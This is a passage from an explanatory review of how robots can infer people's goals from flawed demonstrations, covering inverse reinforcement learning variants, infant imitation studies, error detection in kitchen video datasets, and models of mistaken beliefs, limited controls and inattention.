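Here $d_k$ records how often demonstrator $k$ takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The first term is the best total reward anyone could get under $r$, and the second is what the demonstrator gets. The method fixes the scale of the rewards because shrinking them all would otherwise make any reward function fit.

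In the kettle scene, the short route is best if the parent's goal is "speed only", but scores 2 below the best route if the goal is "speed and safety". If the robot assumes that the parent's choice never scores more than 1 below the best, it rules out "speed and safety". If it allows a gap of 2, it can't rule out either goal.

Suppose a grandparent takes the long route, and the robot knows that the grandparent never falls short by more than 0.5. The long route falls short by 1 under "speed only", so the robot excludes that objective and keeps "speed and safety". One careful person is enough to exclude "speed only", however often the parent takes the short route, but with the standard model, five short trips outweighed one long trip.

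Kim and colleagues proved that the robot can recover suitable objectives even if none of the demonstrators is close to optimal, as long as their combined strengths cover enough of the task. They tested this in a grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and ignored the rest. With one demonstrator, the best behaviour fell short by 0.389 under the inferred objective, and with 20 it fell short by only 0.043. For a version of maximum entropy IRL, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550.

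The portals suit the method because each demonstrator knows something different. If all the demonstrators take the same short cut, each new one adds the same constraint, and the set of possible objectives doesn't shrink further. The method also requires choosing limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results, but a limit that is too tight can exclude the true objective.

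Even with good limits, many objectives usually remain possible, including one that values everything equally. Kim and colleagues choose among them by finding the objective under which the demonstrators most outperform a poor policy, such as acting at random. This method also relies on an assumption about people, though a mild one.

### Choosing what to watch

If the robot already has the right behavioural model, it can learn faster by choosing the settings in which people give demonstrations. In the method by Villin and colleagues, a program tracks which parts of the objective the demonstrations have revealed, then requests another in the setting that should reveal most about the rest. In a home, changing the setting might mean moving the table or closing a door.

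In one test, the program could choose among 100 mazes. A version that chose actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a version that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. The active version often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that they had no preference among the other squares.

Some error remains however many demonstrations people give. If the program selects $n$ settings and gets $m$ demonstrations in each, then under certain conditions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the robot's loss in a new home $P$ is at most about

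$$\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm} + g_\perp(P)\,B^2.$$

In the first term, $d_U$ counts the independent parts of the objective that the available settings can reveal, and $d_\star$ also reflects how variable the demonstrations are. This term shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, but the second term doesn't. The second term depends on $B$, a limit on the size of the objective's weights, and on $g_\perp(P)$, which measures how much good behaviour in the new home depends on things that none of the settings reveal.

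For example, if a privacy filter has removed every child from the video, more hours of footage won't show how people weigh speed against a child's safety. The robot would then misjudge that trade-off in homes with children, where the error matters most.

Villin and colleagues' bound on the extra error from a misspecified model holds only if one slightly different objective can explain the person's behaviour in every setting. A habit the person has only in their own kitchen may not meet that condition.

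### Information that breaks the tie

A robot can get evidence about a person's biases from tasks in which it already knows the goal, as in Shah and colleagues' Algorithm 1. If someone agrees to make tea without sugar and then adds sugar, the robot can identify the error without inferring what the person wanted. It still has to assume that the same bias affects other tasks.

People could also label some examples of biases. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) hopes that a few labels would let a program make sense of everything people have written about preferences and errors, including psychology papers. Without labels, the program could treat those papers as just more behaviour to predict. But he also describes a pessimistic case in which biases and preferences are so entangled that a few labels don't generalise, since some biases may resemble preferences more than they resemble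 other biases.

A robot can also point out something the person may have overlooked, then ask for new demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* assumes that the person's objective stays the same but that they act on what was pointed out more reliably. If the parent goes around the play area after a reminder about the child, that suggests they were inattentive on the earlier trips.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A parent may take the short route past the child with the kettle every day and still object when a robot does it. If the robot assumes that both responses come from the same preferences, the difference suggests that at least one response is biased. This works only if approval and action have different biases. A parent who has carried the kettle past the child for years without an accident may see nothing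 wrong with the robot doing it too.

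## How can a robot recognise a slip or a failed attempt?

A robot can recognise a slip most easily when the person notices and corrects it. If someone sweetens a guest's tea, then pours it away and makes another cup without sugar, they probably never wanted the sugar. Children can draw similar conclusions at 18 months, and computer programs can do so in simple simulated worlds. However, current video systems are poor at spotting corrections, and people never correct some slips.

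### Infants who finish what an adult could not

*Understanding the Intentions of Others* (Meltzoff, 1995) tested whether 18-month-olds copy what an adult does or what the adult is trying to do. The study divided 40 children into four groups of ten and used five toys that none of them could have seen before. One group watched an adult succeed with each toy three times, and another watched him fail three times. For example, he tried to pull a dumbbell apart, but one hand slipped off the end. He aimed a stick at a button and missed to the left, then to the right, then too high. He never named the task or looked disappointed. The other two groups were controls, who saw neither the finished act nor an attempt at it.

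Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. The children who had seen only failures did what the adult had been trying to do, such as pulling the dumbbell apart. In a second experiment, children watched a mechanical device trace the same movements as the adult's hand, and they didn't produce the intended acts. Seeing the movement wasn't enough, so the children apparently had to assume that someone was trying to achieve something. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) makes a similar assumption, but behavioural cloning doesn't.

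*The Understanding of Intentions, Desires and Beliefs in Young Children with Autism* acknowledges that some psychologists doubt this task measures an understanding of intentions rather than desires. The distinction matters little for a robot here, because knowing that the adult wants the dumbbell in two pieces is enough for it to help.

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, gave infants a spoken clue to whether an action was intended. Twenty infants watched an adult make something interesting happen by performing pairs of actions on objects. The adult said "There!" after intended actions and "Woops!" after accidental ones. The infants copied almost twice as many of the intended actions as of the accidental ones. A robot could use such exclamations too, but not if it learns from a collection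 without sound, such as HubEgo-100K.

### How people notice their own errors

*Detection of Everyday Errors*, by the psychologist Abigail Sellen, examines how people noticed nearly 600 everyday errors recorded in a diary study. *Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Bremers, Pabst and colleagues (2023), reprints her figures for the 527 errors she could classify. The table adds invented kitchen examples and the signs each might leave in a recording.

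| How the person found out | Share of errors (percent) | Kitchen example | What a recording might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived the action itself | 11.2 | Feels that the jar in their hand is the wrong one | The hand stops and goes back |
| Perceived its consequences | 39.5 | Sees milk in the tea of a guest who drinks it black | A pause, then a fresh cup |
| Could not carry on | 7.6 | Tries to put a lid on a pan it doesn't fit | Repeated attempts, then a different lid |
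| Remembered a forgotten step, or got stuck without it | 26.2 | Remembers to turn on the oven | A return to an earlier step |
| Heard it from someone else | 15.6 | A guest tastes the tea and complains | Nothing, unless the guest is in the recording |

People noticed the consequences of an error more than three times as often as they noticed the wrong action itself. Software that looks only for interrupted movements would therefore miss most repairs. It would need to connect the fresh cup of tea with an error made a minute earlier, which it can't do if the clip ends before the person tastes the tea. The 15.6 percent figure also probably underestimates the share of errors that people fail to notice themselves, because a diary can't include errors that nobody noticed.

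Bremers and colleagues suggest that robots could detect their own failures from people's gaze, facial expressions and gestures. The same cues might reveal a person's slip, but a camera worn on the forehead doesn't film the wearer's face. Facial expressions also have many causes, so Bremers and colleagues recommend treating them as signals that correlate with failure, without assuming a fixed meaning.

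### Inferring the goal of a failed plan

Some attempts fail because the person didn't think far enough ahead. For example, a cook might use the last of the milk in the pancakes and then have none for the sauce. A robot that assumes the cook planned well would conclude that the cook didn't want sauce.

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan only a little at a time. In their model, a person with goal $g$ mentally explores a limited number of possible situations, carries out the best partial plan found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The number of situations explored varies at random. The search is also imperfect, because the person considers situation $s$ next with probability

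$$P(s) \propto e^{-(c(s)+h(s,g))/\gamma}.$$

Here $c(s)$ is the cost of reaching the situation, $h(s,g)$ is a rough estimate of its distance from the goal, and $\gamma$ sets how random the search is. Unlike the Boltzmann-rational model, which makes each action random, this model makes the planning random, and the person then follows the plan consistently until it runs out.

If the robot sees every situation exactly and actions have fixed effects, the probability of each goal after $t$ steps is

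$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\sum_{p_{1:t}}\prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)\,P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau),$$

where $p_\tau$ is the person's plan at step $\tau$. The sum covers every series of plans the person might have had, which is far too many to calculate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore approximate it with a program that keeps a limited set of hypotheses:

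1. The program starts with several hypotheses for each possible goal, all with empty plans.
2. If a hypothesis has no plan for the current moment, the program simulates a short, imperfect search towards that goal and adds the result.
3. It compares each hypothesis with what the person does next, and gives more weight to those that predicted it.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it copies the strong ones and drops the weak ones.
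5. It can also bring back a goal that it had dropped, or replace a plan from the point where the person departed from it.

The program was tested in a maze with three gems, where each key opens one door and can't be used again. In one example, a simulated player picked up a key, and the program rated the yellow gem as the player's most likely goal. When the player turned back to fetch a second key, the program correctly switched to the blue gem. In another example, the player used its only key on the first of the doors in front of the blue gem and could no longer reach the gem. The program still inferred that the blue gem was the player's goal.

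The comparison program was Bayesian IRL with the Boltzmann-rational model, which was given the player's whole path in advance as an advantage. In the example with the second key, it still favoured the yellow gem after the player turned back. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, a player is fairly likely to undo earlier moves by chance, so the reversal provided little evidence. Eight people also guessed the player's goals on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the new program's and 0.51 with Bayesian IRL's.

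The accuracy results are less one-sided. On a larger set of simulated maze paths, the new program's top guess was right 74 percent of the time at the halfway point, compared with 60 percent for IRL. Three quarters of the way through, IRL was right 80 percent of the time and the new program 74 percent. But IRL did no better than chance without its advance look at the path. The new program's task was easier because the simulated players who planned badly followed the model it assumed. On paths from five real people, the new program's top guess at the three-quarter point was right 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in a word-building game with lettered blocks.

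This approach explains poor planning better than it explains slips. In the model, people always follow their current plan, so if someone absent-mindedly sugars a guest's tea, the program has to find a plan that includes sugar. A version with uncertain outcomes could account for fumbles and spills, but a habit that interrupts the plan would need a separate term.

The program also chooses from a fixed list of goals, and nobody has such a list for a household. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes a later method that suggests goals based on what it observes. In the word-building game, it proposes "pink" after seeing the letter i stacked on n. A kitchen robot might similarly propose pancakes when it sees flour, eggs and milk.

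The computer scientists Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson use failures differently, as examples of what to avoid. Their method extends maximum causal entropy IRL to find an objective that leads to behaviour resembling the successful demonstrations and differing from the failed ones. A robot could therefore learn something from the spilled-coffee demonstrations that teleoperators normally delete. But unlike the children in Meltzoff's study, the robot needs someone to label the failures first, and it still needs successful demonstrations to learn the goal.

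### What current systems detect in video

Researchers who train software to find errors in first-person video mostly use footage they recorded for the purpose. *CaptainCook4D* (Peddi, Arya and colleagues, 2023) shows eight people cooking 24 recipes in ten real kitchens. *EgoOops* (Haneji, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) shows four graduate students doing tasks such as wiring a circuit or making a cardboard box. EgoPER shows people making coffee, tea, oatmeal, quesadillas and tortilla pinwheels.

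| Collection | Videos | Classes of error or repair | Labelled repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptainCook4D | 384 | Preparation, measurement, technique, timing, temperature, missing step, wrong order | No class for them |
| EgoPER | 389 | Omission, addition, modification, slip, correction | 42 corrections in 4,741 labelled segments |
| EgoOops | 50 | Wrong object used, wrong object picked up and released, self-correction, accident, wrong method, other | 7 self-corrections and 24 released objects among 95 labels |

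These classes describe what happened, not what the person intended. In EgoPER, a slip is any attempt that fails to achieve the purpose of its step and needs correcting, such as pouring water into a bowl that doesn't contain the oats. Someone who misread the recipe and meant to use that bowl would get the same label, although Reason would call their error a mistake rather than a slip.

Many of the errors are also deliberate. Peddi and colleagues let participants improvise errors, follow a prepared script with missing or reordered steps, or write their own script. Some participants also made real errors. One cook planned three errors in a cucumber dish and then forgot to peel the cucumber. Half of the EgoOops recordings contain mistakes that the students made on purpose. People acting out an error know it is coming, so they may not hesitate, look surprised or repair it as they normally would.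 The CaptainCook4D participants were also told to be alone in the kitchen, so the recordings can't show how another person would react.

Loginova and Keller (2026), in *How to Correctly Make Mistakes*, had five people review 25 videos with labelled errors from each of four collections. The reviewers counted an error as real only if, without a repair, it would probably spoil the result, prevent a later step or leave something in the wrong state. They judged 74 percent of the labelled errors in CaptainCook4D to be real, 72 percent in EgoOops and 51 percent in EgoPER. They rated the EgoPER errors only 2.67 out of 5 for how naturally a person might make them. Loginova and Keller were promoting their own method of adding artificial errors to videos, but the reviewers agreed closely on which EgoPER errors were real. A detector trained on EgoPER may partly be learning to flag harmless variations.

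In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video*, Feldman, Shimshoni and Dror (2026) trained a vision-language model on EgoPER videos that included errors. As a video plays, the model receives the written instructions, the frames since the last completed action and up to 12 of its earlier judgements. After an action is finished, the model matches it to an instruction and classifies it. The earlier judgements help the model recognise a correction after the slip is out of view.

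The table shows the better model's results on 58 test videos. The F1 score combines the share of real cases the model found with the share of its flags that were right.

| Class | Cases in the test | Found | Wrong or badly timed flags | F1 (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modification | 33 | 28 | 4 | 86.2 |
| Addition | 16 | 13 | 7 | 72.2 |
| Slip | 19 | 11 | 9 | 56.4 |
| Correction | 5 | 3 | 7 | 40.0 |

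The model was good at noticing that someone had stirred with a knife instead of a spoon, but much worse at recognising failed attempts and repairs. This is a problem for goal inference because a repair is the best evidence of what the person wanted. However, the test included only five repairs, which is too few for a reliable score. A version that split the work among three models scored 53.3 percent on repairs and 37.5 percent on slips.

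Models can also attempt the task without special training. Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, gave a large vision-language model a list of recipe steps and a complete video, and asked it to divide the video into steps and flag the errors. On EgoPER, its average F1 score was 41 percent, compared with 39 for the best specially trained system they tested. On CaptainCook4D it scored 17.9. (Feldman and colleagues used different test videos and calculated F1 differently, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.)

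Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EgoErrorVQA*, tested models on detecting whether a given step contained an error and, if so, choosing its type. The best model had an F1 score of 20.8 percent. People scored 73.1 percent, though they still missed about a third of the errors. None of the models identified any case of someone correcting an earlier wrong action. But the models were fairly old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those two were given only eight frames per clip, in which a brief repair is easy to miss. Newer models would probably do better.

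All of these systems had written instructions to compare the video with. Haneji and colleagues give the example of someone using tape, which is wrong only because the instructions call for glue. Feldman and colleagues find omissions by listing the instructions that the model did not detect anyone attempting. Someone filming their own breakfast has no such instructions, and expectations learned from other people would include those people's common errors. A repair is more useful in this case because the person shows what they meant to do. If they tip the water out of the wrong bowl and into the oats, a robot can tell where the water belonged without a recipe.

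### Repairs and changes of mind

A person who undoes a step may have meant to do it and then changed their mind. For example, someone might pour away a cup of tea because they have decided on coffee. A robot can often tell a slip from a change of mind by what the person does next. After a slip, people usually return to the original task and do the step again, while after a change of mind they start on something else.

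Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, designed a robot that detects changes of goal while it cooks with someone. It stores up to 30 recipes and the actions that each might involve. It also tracks several subsets of the person's past actions, any of which might still be relevant. When the person does something new, the robot adds that action to every subset and checks whether each subset still fits a recipe. If none does, it infers that the goal has changed. For example, it might infer this when someone who has been making a salad picks up chocolate.

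The robot then works out which earlier actions could belong to the new recipe. It discards the most specialised ones first and keeps those that many recipes share, such as chopping fruit. It then does actions that would help with many of the remaining recipes, leaving the person with the more distinctive steps, which show what they are making. In tests, the robot identified the new goal faster than it did with the other methods and shortened the task.

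The method might also mistake a slip for a change of mind. If someone reached for the chocolate when they meant to take the olives, it would infer that they now wanted dessert. It also assumes that nobody repeats an action, so it can't represent a person redoing a step. A robot that expected both slips and changes of mind would need to keep the old goal as a possibility for a few more actions, until the person put the chocolate back or began to melt it.

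A robot sometimes can't tell a slip from a change of mind. A person who pours away sweetened tea and makes it again without sugar may have added the sugar by mistake, or may have wanted it at first and then changed their mind. The difference hardly matters if the robot only has to make the next cup, because the person's latest choice is unsweetened tea either way. It does matter if the robot is estimating how often the person slips, or whether they sometimes like sugar.

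### Slips that leave no repair

A repair is strong evidence of a slip, but the absence of a repair is only weak evidence that the person meant what they did. Suppose that one step in 13 is a slip, about the error rate among the healthy tea-makers described earlier. Suppose also that people visibly repair 42 percent of their slips before the recording ends, and undo 2 percent of their intended steps because they change their minds. (The last two numbers are invented.) The odds that a repaired step was a slip are then

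$$\frac{1/13}{12/13}\times\frac{0.42}{0.02} = 1.75,$$

or about 7 to 4. If the person doesn't undo the step, the odds become

$$\frac{1/13}{12/13}\times\frac{0.58}{0.98} \approx 0.05,$$

or about 1 to 20. A repair makes a slip 21 times as likely relative to an intended step, while the lack of one reduces the odds by only about 40 percent. The robot should still treat most unrepaired steps as intended, but mainly because slips are rare.

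With these numbers, 58 percent of slips would have no visible repair. The person may not have noticed the slip, may have noticed it after the camera stopped, or may have decided that the tea was good enough. If a robot treats every step without a visible repair as intended, it will sometimes learn that a guest takes sugar when they don't.

A robot in the person's own home could recognise some of these slips by comparing the same task across occasions. If someone makes tea for the same guest nine times without sugar and once with it, the sugar was probably a slip, even if nobody noticed. The comparison wouldn't help if the person put sugar in the guest's tea by mistake every time.

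## How can mistaken beliefs and awkward controls be told from goals?

Someone who puts sugar in a guest's tea every time may be doing it because they wrongly believe the guest takes sugar, not by accident. A robot should then keep the goal of pleasing the guest but leave out the sugar. Similar reasoning applies when a person overlooks a hazard or can't get a robot arm to do what they want. Researchers have found ways to infer such beliefs and limits from behaviour, but every method has to assume something else about the person.

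### Learning what an operator thinks the controls do

Suppose an operator is used to a robot arm that stops as soon as they release the joystick, and now controls one that coasts for another five centimetres. They keep placing cups too near the edge of the table. A robot that assumes the operator knows about the coasting would infer that they like cups near the edge.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, explain such errors by the person's internal model, meaning their beliefs about what each action does. They assume that people act almost optimally for the world as they picture it:

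$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

Here $T$ is the person's belief about which situation $s'$ will follow if they take action $a$ in situation $s$. $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount rate, and $V(s')$ is what the person can expect to gain from then on. Ordinary IRL assumes that $T$ is accurate and solves for $R$. Reddy and colleagues instead first watch a person do tasks with known goals, which fixes $R$, and search for the $T$ that makes the person's actions most likely. They then use that $T$ to infer the goal of a new task.

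With the coasting arm, the robot could first ask the operator to put cups on a marked spot. If the cups always land five centimetres past it, the robot can infer that the operator meant to put a cup seen near the edge in a later recording further in.

In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of a person with badly wrong beliefs about how moves worked. When IRL used the learned beliefs, it recovered the rewards accurately. A program that estimated rewards and beliefs together, without any known goals, did better than chance but much worse than IRL with the learned beliefs.

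Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, with the landing pad in one of nine places. The players crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. A program searched for the version of the game's physics in which their moves would have made the most sense, and found one that ran more slowly than the real game. To help the players, the program then used this version to work out where they expected the craft to go each time they pressed a key, and fired whichever engine would take it there.

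Players landed significantly more often with this help and crashed less. They took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, and their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

Nobody can directly observe a player's real beliefs, so the success of the assistance is only indirect evidence that the program inferred them correctly. The assistance also slowed the craft by 30 percent on average, which might have helped players whatever they believed. The human study tested assistance, while the test of inferring rewards used simulated people. The method assumes that beliefs stay fixed, which probably suits a practised operator better than someone still learning the controls.

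### Learning the belief and the goal together

A household robot may not already know the goal of any task. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) try to infer people's goals and beliefs together from their ratings of a robot. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that skips the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating, and the robot could wrongly conclude that the owner disliked how it cleaned the other rooms.

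In their model, the owner imagines how the robot ought to behave, given what the owner wants and what they think the robot can do. The expected rating of a sequence of $n$ actions depends on how well it matches:

$$\text{rating} = \text{top rating} \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \tilde\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ gives the probability of each action in the behaviour the owner imagines. The program searches for the rewards and beliefs that best explain the ratings.

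Gong and Zhang tested their program on a grid of 49 squares with a simulated rater who thought the robot's "up" and "down" commands were swapped. Two programs that assumed the rater's beliefs were accurate learned nearly the reverse of what the rater wanted. Gong and Zhang's program got the pattern of the rater's preferences right, though not the exact values.

Gong and Zhang ran a test with people, using a simulated robot that fetches coffee in the rain. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but may make it spill the coffee. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot, and twelve others rated a mobile robot that did the same things. Gong and Zhang had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but people expected it to spill more. In a survey beforehand, people cared more about the humanoid getting wet, by 3.67 to 2.83 on a five-point scale. The program inferred this difference correctly from the ratings.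 A version that assumed people's beliefs were accurate inferred the opposite.

This small study tests only the direction of one difference between two groups, but it shows that a modest misunderstanding about umbrellas can reverse an inferred preference.

Gong and Zhang also respond to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that goals can't be told from biases by behaviour alone. They argue that the proof depends on leaving open how people turn goals into actions. Their model fixes that process and leaves only the goals and beliefs unknown. They concede that several combinations of goals and beliefs may still fit the behaviour, so the program's answer depends partly on its initial assumptions.

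### What the operator could have done

People can understand the controls perfectly and still be unable to do what they want. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* found that lag and awkward controls add pauses and detours. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes someone using a joystick to make an assistive robot arm carry a cup of coffee. The person wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills some.

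A robot using the Boltzmann-rational model compares the recorded movement $\xi$ with a set $\Xi$ of movements that the person could have made instead:

$$P(\xi \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi' \in \Xi} e^{\beta r(\xi')}}.$$

The choice of $\Xi$ can reverse the conclusion. Suppose an operator spills three quarters of a cup of coffee, and their only other option was to spill all of it. The table uses invented numbers and $\beta = 1$. An operator who wants to keep the coffee loses one point for each quarter spilled, and one who wants to pour it out gains one point.

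| Amounts the robot thinks the operator could have spilled | Probability of spilling ¾ if they want to keep the coffee | Probability if they want to pour it out | What the robot infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ¼, ½, ¾ or all | 0.03 | 0.23 | Pour it out, by about 7 to 1 |
| ¾ or all (correct) | 0.73 | 0.27 | Keep it, by about 3 to 1 |
| Only ¾ | 1 | 1 | Nothing |

After three such demonstrations, the robot in the first row would favour pouring by about 400 to 1, while the robot in the last row would still be undecided. Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for people who always choose their best option. In the worst case, a robot that overestimates a person's options becomes certain of the wrong objective, and one that underestimates them learns nothing. Learning nothing is the safer error because the robot can still learn from other evidence.

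People who are trying to teach avoid demonstrating their worse options, so the robot may not see those options even if it waits. If someone can only tilt the cup or turn it over, and $\beta = 5$, the robot has at most a 29 percent chance of seeing the cup turned over in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's program therefore creates alternatives by altering the demonstrations. It adds small random errors and looks for similar movements that need fewer or steadier joystick commands.

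Ten students tested the method on a real arm. In the coffee task, the controls tilted the cup whenever a student moved it across the table. In other tasks, students had to stack a marker while random noise disturbed the arm, or reach a bin with a joystick that couldn't rotate the gripper. Ordinary Bayesian IRL learned to reproduce the students' flawed movements. The new method estimated the true objective more accurately and produced nearly ideal movements, and the students preferred it. However, the researchers designed these limitations themselves, and the method's settings may need adjusting for each environment.

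*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) complicates the advice to underestimate a person's options. In its simulations, when the best option was available to the person and known to the robot, a robot that assumed too few options tended to be overconfident, and one that assumed too many tended to be underconfident. Jonnavittula and Losey found the reverse, but their proof concerns a robot that expects people never to err, whereas the simulated robots expected random errors.

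The worst failures occurred when the robot's list only partly overlapped with the person's real options and the best option was only on the robot's list. Some robots then inferred the opposite of what the person wanted. Jonnavittula and Losey's program could make this error too, since a person with shaky hands may be unable to produce a steadier movement. Underestimating the person's options is safer only if the robot's list contains nothing better than what the person could have done.

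The method also helps little when the choice is between two different plans. Small variations on the short route with the kettle all pass the child, so the robot learns almost nothing about how much the parent cares about safety by comparing them.

### What the person noticed

A person may not notice every available option. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never saw a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes they saw both would infer that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

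Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer what people tend to ignore. In their model, a person in situation $s$ picks a set of objects $C$ to think about, and plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of picking a set is

$$P(C \mid s) \propto e^{V(s,\pi_C) - |C| + H_\lambda(s,C)}.$$

The first term, $V(s,\pi_C)$, is how well the resulting plan would really turn out. The second subtracts one point per object for mental effort. The last, $H_\lambda$, is a learned bias towards or away from certain kinds of object, such as a Californian driver's tendency to overlook ice. The program searches for the biases $\lambda$ that make the person's behaviour most likely.

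Banerjee and colleagues compared this with ordinary IRL on a simulated driver who tended to ignore ice. They gave the IRL program the true rewards for reaching the destination and avoiding obstacles, and let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the driver's randomness and discount rate. Even its best attempt sometimes missed the destination, and it mostly used one of two ice patches that the original driver had crossed about equally often.

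So assuming that the driver likes ice leads to different predictions from assuming that the driver didn't notice it. In a kitchen, ordinary IRL might infer that someone who walks through a puddle doesn't mind wet floors. An attention model could instead infer that they didn't see the puddle and would avoid one they noticed.

Across 1,000 simulated drivers, the program estimated biases about ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate about parked cars, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that drivers usually attended to them whatever their bias. A tendency to overlook toddlers might be hard to estimate for the same reason, at least in people who usually think before walking.

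The program also recovered the biases of simulated drivers from 12 minutes of driving each, in simulated traffic based on real road scenes. But Banerjee and colleagues haven't yet tested it on human behaviour, and it has to be given the person's rewards in advance, so it can't distinguish a parent who overlooked the child from one who didn't mind the risk. *Robots That Know What to Ask* handles uneven attention more simply, by giving each feature of the objective its own $\beta$. A low $\beta$ means the demonstration is weak evidence of how much the person values that feature.

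### What the recording leaves out

Sometimes the person saw more than the recording contains, as when the Maniformer team's operators could see a block that the robot couldn't. *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar problem with mobile robots. Policies did substantially better when operators could see only the robot's camera feed, though this may have made the demonstrations less efficient.

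That solution works only for new recordings. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much information existing recordings might lack. Suppose a parent carries the kettle by the short route three days out of four and by the long route on the fourth. Ordinary IRL would infer that the parent prefers the short route and errs a quarter of the time. But the parent may be taking the long route on the days when the child is at home, which the camera doesn't show.

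Their program first finds a single objective that explains all the recordings as well as possible. It then keeps that objective and gives each recording $n$ its own adjustment $z_n$, which changes the value of certain actions in certain places. It looks for the smallest adjustments that make the behaviour nearly optimal:

$$\min_{z} \sum_n \|z_n\| \quad \text{such that the remaining mismatch is at most } \zeta.$$

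In a simulation where one hidden fact determined whether travellers turned left or right, the average adjustment was 1.2. It was 1.1 when the same fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts did. The adjustments were concentrated around where travellers turned. In hospital records of treatment for low blood pressure, the average adjustment was 13.7 when the program saw only the time, and 5.6 when it saw all the recorded measurements.

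The adjustments also raised the share of treatments that the program matched in the full hospital records from 63 to 89 percent. This is weaker evidence, because the program fits each adjustment to the same actions it has to match. The sizes of the adjustments are more useful, because a robot maker could learn from them that something unrecorded matters near the play area, though not what it is.

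The method assumes that the people in the recordings are experts who act almost optimally. That may be reasonable for doctors in intensive care, but it is a poor assumption for the cooks in Raleigh. If a cook sometimes forgets to wash their hands, the program would wrongly infer a hidden reason for it.

### When can beliefs and preferences be estimated together?

Economists have worked on this problem for decades, using models of how people choose among a few distinct options. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the information that behaviour provides. In a chore with ten situations and three possible actions in each, perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour amounts to 20 independent numbers. Their objective, beliefs and discount rate together involve about 300. Economists therefore add assumptions:

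| What the economist assumes | What the choices can then reveal | A household version |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is known, and beliefs have a fairly simple form | The person's beliefs | An operator agrees to put a cup on a marked spot |
| Beliefs are accurate, the discount rate is known, and one action in each situation has a known value | The value of the other actions | Leaving the cup where it is counts as zero |
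| Beliefs are accurate, and the person acts in two settings where actions have sufficiently different effects | The whole objective, apart from a constant | The same person uses two quite different robot arms |
| The task has a deadline, and payoffs and beliefs stay the same throughout | The person's beliefs | Someone has to finish cooking by seven |

Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that uses the first approach. We can safely assume that a server wants to win the game, so their choice of where to serve reveals what they believe about their chances. Reddy and colleagues' method relies on the same logic.

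The second approach can give the wrong objective even when the model fits the person's behaviour perfectly. If leaving a dirty pan in the sink does bother someone, counting it as zero is an error that may appear only when the robot acts in a new setting.

The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes the approach with a deadline. For tasks without one, economists can assume that people are right about one feature of the situation and estimate their beliefs about the rest. The survey also describes a study that found biased beliefs at Burger King. Assuming those beliefs were accurate made competition seem to matter much less than it did.

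Other economists study people who choose how closely to look before deciding. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) shows that, in a simple case, an economist who has worked out people's preferences and how much effort it takes them to look closely can also infer their initial beliefs, even if those are wrong. But if the economist doesn't know the beliefs at the start, choices may reveal only some features of the preferences. All these results also require a great many observations of the same few situations, which most household video doesn't provide.

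### Can a belief excuse anything?

A robot that allows for mistaken beliefs could attribute any action to one. Reddy and colleagues point out that, with only one known task, their program could explain everything a person did by assuming the person expected every action to lead straight to the goal. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough adjustment could similarly encode everything the person did.

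One approach is to require the same belief to explain what the operator does in several tasks. An operator might think that pushing the stick left puts the cup on the mark, but can't also think that the same push puts it in the sink. In Reddy and colleagues' simulations, the inferred beliefs became more accurate with more known tasks.

They also limited how strange a belief could be. In one version, the person could confuse the effects of the available commands, such as left and right, but couldn't expect an effect that no command had. This helped when the person's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

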